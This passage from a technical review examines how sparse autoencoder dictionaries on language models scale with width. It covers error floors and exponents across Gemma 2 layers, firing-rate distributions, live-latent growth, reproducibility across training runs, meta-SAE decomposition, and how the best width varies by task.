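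How well the method separates the parts also depends on the data. Engels and colleagues tested it on artificial activations built from an SAE's own latents, with known amounts of noise added. The estimates of the dense and introduced parts correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built the activations from 100,000 random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. Its estimates for language models are therefore reliable only if real features are arranged more like SAE latents than like random directions.

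### Failing on the same tokens

If most of the error on each token came from a few missing features, a wider SAE should have much lower error on tokens with a newly learned feature and nearly the same error on others. Engels and colleagues tested this by comparing SAEs of different widths on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60. They predicted the wider SAE's error on each token by multiplying the narrower SAE's squared error by the same constant for every token.

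The predictions were accurate, though less so for SAEs that differed more in width. Wider SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as narrower ones, with slightly smaller errors. The researchers split each token's error into a linear part, which shrank as width increased, and a nonlinear part, which mostly stayed the same.

This is consistent with most of the error coming from components that added latents do not capture. It does not rule out missing features, because a token in a technical passage, for example, could contain dozens of rare features and remain hard to reconstruct after the SAE had learned one or two of them. But the result makes it unlikely that the error comes mainly from isolated missing features that the next doubling of the width would add.

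### Fits for every layer of Gemma 2

Gao and colleagues fitted their joint law to one layer of GPT-4. In May 2026, Zaher and colleagues extended the analysis to 844 of the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Most layers have SAEs at only two widths, about 16,000 and either 65,000 or 128,000 latents. Two widths are too few to estimate a floor, so they fitted a power law without one at those layers. Three layers in each model have SAEs at up to seven widths, and there they also fitted the full form with a floor.

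In fits without a floor, the exponent at an L0 of 50 was high in the first layers, low in the middle layers, and higher again about five sixths of the way through the model. The exponent at that depth was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 fit's value of 0.18 at the same relative depth and sparsity.

Including a floor changed the exponents considerably. The table shows the two extremes among the three Gemma 2 2B layers with enough widths. Its last column is calculated from the exponents.

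| Layer | Exponent without a floor | Exponent with a floor | Floor as a share of the error at 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least curved | 0.23 | 0.38 | 46% |
| Most curved | 0.12 | 0.40 | 76% |

The calculation uses a formula that Zaher and colleagues derived for the slope between two widths N₁ and N₂ when the true curve has a floor:

$$a_{\text{no floor}} = a - \frac{1}{\ln(N_2/N_1)} \ln\frac{1 + B/R_2}{1 + B/R_1}$$

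Here R₁ and R₂ are the reducible parts of the error at the two widths. With a floor included in the fit, the reducible error falls at nearly the same rate in both layers, but less of the error is reducible in the most curved layer. Without a floor, the exponents would make added latents seem about half as helpful in that layer.

Curvature and intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which nearby activations vary) predicted these differences between layers. The researchers left out blocks of neighboring layers, fitted a formula to the rest and used it to predict the left-out layers' exponents from fits without a floor. The two measures together explained 83 percent of the variation in the smaller model and 96 percent in the larger one, while formulas based only on a layer's depth explained at most 18 percent. At the six layers with enough widths to estimate a floor, the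 floor was also higher where curvature and intrinsic dimension were higher, but six layers are too few to separate the effects of the two measures.

The artificial manifolds in the same study contained no noise or rare features, but the reconstruction error for curved manifolds with more than six dimensions was still noticeable even with 4,096 latents. Residual error can therefore be large even when no features remain undiscovered.

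Zaher and colleagues explain the effect by counting directions. Near a given point, a d-dimensional manifold extends in d directions and can bend in up to d(d+1)/2 more. At the six Gemma layers, d was between about 15 and 26, so covering all these directions could take between 135 and 377 active latents, far more than an L0 of 50 allows. Curvature can therefore explain why the error falls slowly at practical widths. It does not support their claim that the error would persist even with unlimited width, because a latent pointing directly at each activation would remove it.

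Differences in training also affect the fitted floors. The SAEs with up to 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, and those with 1 million were trained on 16 billion. The convergence trend from GPT-4 suggests that the widest would have needed about 60 billion. If wide SAEs have too much error because they are undertrained, the curve flattens, and the fitted floor and exponent are both too high. This may be one reason why the exponents of 0.38 to 0.40 are about twice those for GPT-4. The differences between layers are more reliable because all layers had the same training schedule.

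The curve may also have no floor. Zaher and colleagues compared a fit with a floor to three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws, which has no floor. The fit with a floor scored best at five of the six layers on a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters. But if the second power law were as shallow as the one for Gaussian noise, the sum would be hard to tell apart from a curve with a floor over so few widths.

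### Whether the exponent measures feature frequencies

If each feature needed only one latent, the loss exponent would equal α and measure how quickly features become rarer. But in the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, the exponent is the smaller of α and β, so it could instead measure how quickly the error on common manifolds falls as more latents tile them.

The source of the remaining error also differs between these cases. When α is smaller, the errors on missing features and on features that already have latents fall at the same rate. When β is smaller, the error on missing features falls faster. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making the dictionary 100 times wider would divide the error from missing features by 5, but the error from features with latents by only 1.26. Most of the error in a very wide dictionary would then come from common features, even though many rare ones were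 still missing.

The GPT-4 fit is evidence against reading the exponent directly as a measure of feature frequencies. The exponent rises from 0.10 at k = 8 to 0.22 at k = 128 with the same language model and text, and feature frequencies cannot depend on how many latents an SAE may use per token. A likely reason for the rise is that with a small k, a latent for a rare feature can fire only by displacing another useful latent, which reduces the benefit of adding the rare one. Gao and colleagues also found steeper curves for TopK than for ReLU SAEs at the same L0, so the exponent depends on the SAE design as well.

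Error depends on how strongly a feature is present as well as how often. If frequency falls with rank i as i^−(1+α) and squared strength falls as i^−s, then with N latents, one per feature, the error from missing features falls as N^−(α+s). An exponent of 0.2 could mean α = 0.2 with equal strengths, or α = 0.3 with rarer features slightly stronger (s = −0.1). Among the latents that Gao and colleagues measured, firing rates were roughly log-normal, but the logarithm of importance, which includes strength, was closer to a Laplace distribution, whose heavier tails correspond to power laws in importance itself.

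If strengths are roughly equal and the allocation model holds, the loss exponent still gives a lower limit for both α and β. For GPT-4, that limit would be about 0.16 to 0.22, and the threshold frequency for a dedicated latent would fall as about N^−1.2. This is within the range consistent with the Claude 3 Sonnet measurements, N^−0.7 to N^−1.3. The Gemma exponents with a floor imply a steeper fall, of about N^−1.4. These figures come from different language models and SAE designs, so the agreement for GPT-4 is only weak support for the allocation model, and the mismatch for Gemma is only weak evidence against it.

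## Does the distribution settle as dictionaries grow?

The allocation model assumes an endless list of features, so a wider dictionary always finds more. A real language model might have only a finite number. A wide enough dictionary could then hold them all, and its firing rates might stop changing with further width. That could mean any of four things:

- The firing-rate histogram stays in the same place.
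- The histogram moves but keeps its shape, so that dictionaries of all widths look alike once we multiply each rate by N/L0.
- The same latents fire above some fixed rate, such as 1 token in 1,000, at every width.
- The number of live latents levels off.

Some of these can happen without the others. For example, the most active latents could stay the same while rare ones keep multiplying.

### The position of the histogram

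If L0 stays fixed while the number of live latents keeps growing, the histogram of firing rates must shift toward zero. The firing rates sum to L0, so at most L0/f latents can fire at a rate of f or more. For any f above zero, the share of live latents that fire this often therefore shrinks toward zero.

The histogram could stop moving only if the number of live latents stopped growing or if L0 grew along with it.

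### The number of live latents

Counts of live latents show no sign of approaching a limit so far. If a count were leveling off, the factor by which it grows with each doubling of the width would fall toward 1.

| SAEs | Width | Live latents | Growth per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.05 to 4.19 million | 1.03 to 2.73 million | 1.63 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.19 to 33.6 million | 2.73 to 11.7 million | 1.63 |
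| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 residual stream, L0 of 32 | 16,384 to 32,768 | 12,000 to 17,700 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 residual stream, L0 of 32 | 32,768 to 65,536 | 17,700 to 25,600 | 1.44 |
| *ELROND* | 2,048 to 8,192 | 1,497 to 3,151 | 1.45 |
| *ELROND* | 16,384 to 65,536 | 4,488 to 9,228 | 1.43 |

The factor hardly changes within each series. Live latents grew roughly as N^0.7 in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries and as the square root of N in the other two series.

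These growth rates depend on both the training method and the language model. Gao and colleagues used countermeasures against dead latents and kept about 15 million latents alive in their widest GPT-4 dictionary, so at least that many latents can fire on GPT-4's activations.

The size of the test sample limits the number of live latents that can be counted, because a latent counts as alive only if it fires at least once in the sample. With an L0 of 32, a sample of 10 million tokens contains 320 million firings, so it can contain at most 320 million live latents. Well before the count reached that number, many latents would fire too rarely for the sample to measure their rates, and they would pile up at the left edge of the histogram. An apparent limit on live latents would therefore be little evidence of a real one unless it stayed the same in larger samples.

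### The shape of the histogram

Multiplying each latent's firing rate by N/L0 expresses it as a multiple of the mean rate. When many latents are dead, N_alive/L0 is a better multiplier because it compares each latent with the average live one. If firing rates were log-normal with the same spread at every width, the rescaled histograms would coincide.

The averages that O'Neill and colleagues reported for computer science abstracts were consistent with a distribution that kept its shape as dictionary width increased at k = 64, but at k = 16 the distribution seemed to stretch. A single average cannot describe a whole distribution, and their dictionary widths span only a factor of four.

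The histogram is most likely to stay the same when k rises in proportion to the width, because the mean rate then stays constant, but even then it changed somewhat. In the same data, going from 3,072 latents with k = 16 to 12,288 with k = 64 raised the typical rate (the geometric mean) from 35 to 63 percent of the ordinary mean, which did not change, so the rates became more equal. Peter and Søgaard found slightly flatter rank-frequency curves in their wider Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, which also suggests that rates become more equal with width. But they trained each SAE on only 50 million tokens, so incomplete training could explain part of the flattening.

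The shape also depends on the SAE design. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three designs at an L0 of 32. The median latent fired on 0.43 percent of tokens in TopK SAEs, 0.24 percent in SAEs that also use gradients to choose the active latents, and 1.10 percent in SAEs trained to preserve the language model's output. If the three had the same width, their rescaled medians would differ by a factor of more than four. So even a shape that persisted across widths would depend on the training method as well as the language model.

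If a latent that fires on 40 percent of tokens appears at every width, the right-hand end of the rescaled histogram must keep moving outward as dictionaries grow, and only the rest of the histogram can keep its shape. With k = 32, such a latent is 26 times as active as the average latent in a dictionary of 2,048, and about 26,000 times as active as the average in a dictionary of 2 million.

### Latents that fire often

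The most active latents seem to recur across dictionary widths. Gao and colleagues found that the position, first-token and repetition latents recurred in GPT-2 Small dictionaries of different widths, and that the first-token latent's most common activation varied only from 14.6 to 14.8.

The ten most active latents often included pairs with nearly opposite decoder columns. Gao and colleagues suspected that optimization had failed and that the weaker latent of each pair was cancelling spurious activations of the stronger one. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* offers another explanation, which is that an SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along a line.

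The same paper tests whether dense latents come from the language model or from SAE training. The researchers removed the directions that dense latents covered from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained new SAEs on what was left. The new SAEs had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

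One pair of opposite latents consistently covered the direction in which the activations vary most. Changing the width or L0 neither removed such latents nor added many more. This is good evidence that some dense latents reflect lasting properties of the activations, although the researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

At lower rates, the set of latents that fire above the chosen rate is less likely to stay constant as the dictionary grows, because a broad latent may split into narrower ones that all fire below that rate. In Peng and colleagues' study of text embeddings, about 30 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 were missing from at least one larger dictionary.

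### Agreement between training runs

Comparing two dictionaries of the same width gives a baseline for comparing dictionaries of different widths. If training the same SAE twice produces largely different latents, changing the width is unlikely to preserve them.

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose measured this agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched the two SAEs' latents one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder rows and once using decoder columns. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents, and two with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

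Those two figures come from different language models, but agreement also fell as dictionaries got wider on Pythia-160M alone. If wider dictionaries were approaching a single set of features, agreement should rise. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale".

Part of the decline may come from undertraining the wider dictionaries, since Paulo and Belrose found that agreement rose with training time. But longer training does not always help. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that as training tokens increased, agreement between runs rose along an S-shaped curve at k = 64 and 128 but stayed near zero at k = 256.

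It also reports that statistics from a single run can predict which latents will reappear in another. A classifier using six such statistics would rank a stable latent above an unstable one about 87 percent of the time. Whether a latent recurs therefore doesn't depend only on the random starting weights.

Latents that fire more often tend to appear in more runs, but there are many exceptions. In the Pythia-160M dictionaries, the most active latents appeared in all nine runs and the rarest appeared in only one. Between these extremes, many latents that appeared in only one run fired more often than the average shared latent. *Position* describes experiments on artificial data with nearly Zipfian frequencies, using dictionaries of 80 to 10,000 latents. More active latents were more reproducible, and the relationship was stronger in wide dictionaries.

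In the largest study of agreement between runs, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Latents that reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs fired on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.18 percent for those that reappeared in at most 5 percent of runs.

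The unstable latents also had much less effect than the stable ones on the reconstruction and the language model's predictions, even though Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for their lower activity.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they covered nearly the same subspace in every run. This can happen because different sets of directions can span the same subspace, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data, where SAEs recovered a known subspace but divided it into different latents each time.

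The firing-rate histogram counts the latents at each rate without identifying them, so two runs that share few latents can have almost identical histograms. A stable histogram would therefore not be evidence of a stable set of features.

The measured agreement also depends on how researchers match latents. *Beyond SAEs* gives an example from sparse coding, a method that searches for the best active entries on each input instead of computing them with a single encoder layer. One entry responded to the same pattern in three runs, but the decoder similarities between one run's version and the other two were 0.65 and 0.79. A threshold of 0.7 would accept only the second match.

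Agreement can also result from how training starts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* attributes the reported stability of latents in one design, the archetypal dictionary, to identical starting weights.

### An ideal set of features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that an SAE would find if its dictionary had unlimited width. On this view, a narrow dictionary uses one latent for a cluster of similar features, and splitting gradually separates them. In the same paper, they took no position on whether neural networks are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

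If the ideal set contained M features, the number of live latents would level off at M. Any further latents would be dead or duplicates, and at a fixed L0 the histogram would stop changing. The live counts above do not level off, so if such a set exists, either it is larger than any dictionary tested so far or the SAEs keep splitting features after finding all of them.

The conjecture cannot hold literally for the usual training loss, which rewards an SAE of unlimited width for giving each data point its own latent. A weaker version may still hold, in which dictionaries change very little over some range of widths before they start to memorize individual data points. If so, that range lies beyond the widths in the table or appears only with better training.

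### Features too rare to find

Chris Olah suggested in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* that some features may be too rare for any practical dictionary to find. He compared them to dark matter, which astronomers can detect only indirectly.

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary with about 13 million learned features had latents for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and could answer questions about street intersections. Each neighborhood presumably has at least a hundred shops, streets and parks, so Olah inferred that the model has at least 100 times as many features as the dictionary contained, and probably more. Features for memorized passages of text could add many others.

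A dictionary that captured every feature would need at least 1.3 billion live latents. With an L0 of 300, the average live latent would fire only about twice in 10 million tokens, so the usual test would classify many working latents as dead. The missing features would outnumber the known ones by about 100 to 1, but each would matter less. If feature frequencies followed Zipf's law, features ranked between 13 million and 1.3 billion would account for only about a fifth of all feature occurrences.

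The number of facts a model stores does not set a minimum number of features. A model can store information about a coffee shop without having a separate feature for it, just as a few broad latents can together identify New York City.

Olah also said that finding features below some frequency may be "effectively impossible" without major breakthroughs, but that a far more efficient form of dictionary learning could change this.

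### Breaking latents into smaller parts

Leask and colleagues reject the idea that a wide enough SAE would find the right set of latents. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). SAE stitching had already shown that narrow dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether the latents of wide dictionaries are atomic, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the latents of the first.

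The meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 Small dictionary instead of on activation vectors, and it reconstructed each column from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents. About four meta-latents were active on each column, so the average meta-latent was active for about 85 of the original latents.

For example, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

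The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder columns. Leask and colleagues also tested whether a language model, GPT-4o-mini, could identify a latent from descriptions of the meta-latents active on it. The model picked the latent's description from five options and was correct for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width (3,072 latents). When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. Many latents in the wide dictionary therefore seem to combine ideas that a narrow dictionary represents separately.

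This is strong evidence that some latents in wide dictionaries are combinations. It is weaker evidence that all of them are, because the meta-SAE left 45 percent of the variance unexplained, and the unexplained part could include something specific to Einstein. Even though the Einstein latent shares components with other latents, a language model could still represent Einstein with a dedicated direction that lies close to the directions for science and Germany.

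Latents for combinations of features could keep the number of live latents growing even if the model had a finite set of basic features. For example, 2,304 basic features form about 2.65 million pairs. A latent for a pair fires only when both features are present, so it fires no more often than either one does. A growing dictionary could keep adding these rarer latents without capturing any new basic features, so the rising live counts are not evidence for Olah's estimate.

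Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. They studied only two language models, and none of their dictionaries had millions of latents.

### Choosing a width by purpose

Even if no width is correct in general, researchers can choose one that works for their purpose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths on the task at hand. In the results so far, the best width depends on the task, the language model and the SAE design.

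*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven SAE designs at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. On Gemma 2 2B, wider dictionaries generally preserved more of the language model's performance, and their individual latents had better interpretability scores. But absorption got worse in nearly every design, and Matryoshka SAEs declined only slightly.

Most wide dictionaries were also worse at isolating a concept. In one test, a classifier had learned to rely on both a person's profession and their gender. The researchers switched off a few latents related to gender and checked whether the classifier became better at identifying professions. Scores fell with width for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. The decline remained when the researchers switched off more latents, so it did not arise simply because a fixed number of latents is a smaller share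 of a wide dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting spread the concept of gender across too many latents.

The higher interpretability scores may partly reflect lower firing rates. In this test, a language model writes a description of a latent and then uses it to predict which passages activate the latent. The passages that do not activate it are chosen at random, so a description can be much too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" scores well on an older test with a similar weakness. They expected this problem to get worse as latents become rarer and more specific.

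Gao and colleagues also searched their GPT-2 Small dictionaries for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. Wider dictionaries generally contained better latents. A dictionary can score well on this test with one good latent per task, even if other parts of the concept are scattered across other latents, which may be why the results differ from those for removing a concept.

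The unlearning experiments of Hatua and colleagues suggest one reason the best width varies between language models. The researchers scored how selectively they could suppress knowledge about invented authors. They also counted the latents active on both the text to forget and the text to retain, and divided that by the number active on either. The table gives this overlap for all live latents.

| Language model | Unlearning score, 4K latents | Unlearning score, 64K latents | Overlap, 4K latents | Overlap, 64K latents |
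|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Wider dictionaries improved scores in the three models where they reduced the overlap between the two kinds of text, but not in GPT-2 Small, where the overlap stayed the same. Overlap does not explain all of the improvement. In Llama 3.2 1B, it had already fallen to 0.34 at 16,000 latents, but the score kept rising from 4.35 to 6.06 as the width grew to 64,000. GPT-2 Small did best with the narrowest dictionary and the others with the widest, so these experiments do not show where the benefit would stop for the larger models.

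More training could also change which width works best. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of every width on 500 million tokens and noted that wider dictionaries may benefit from longer training. They found that most scores were close to their final values after 50 million tokens, but checked this only at a width of 16,000.
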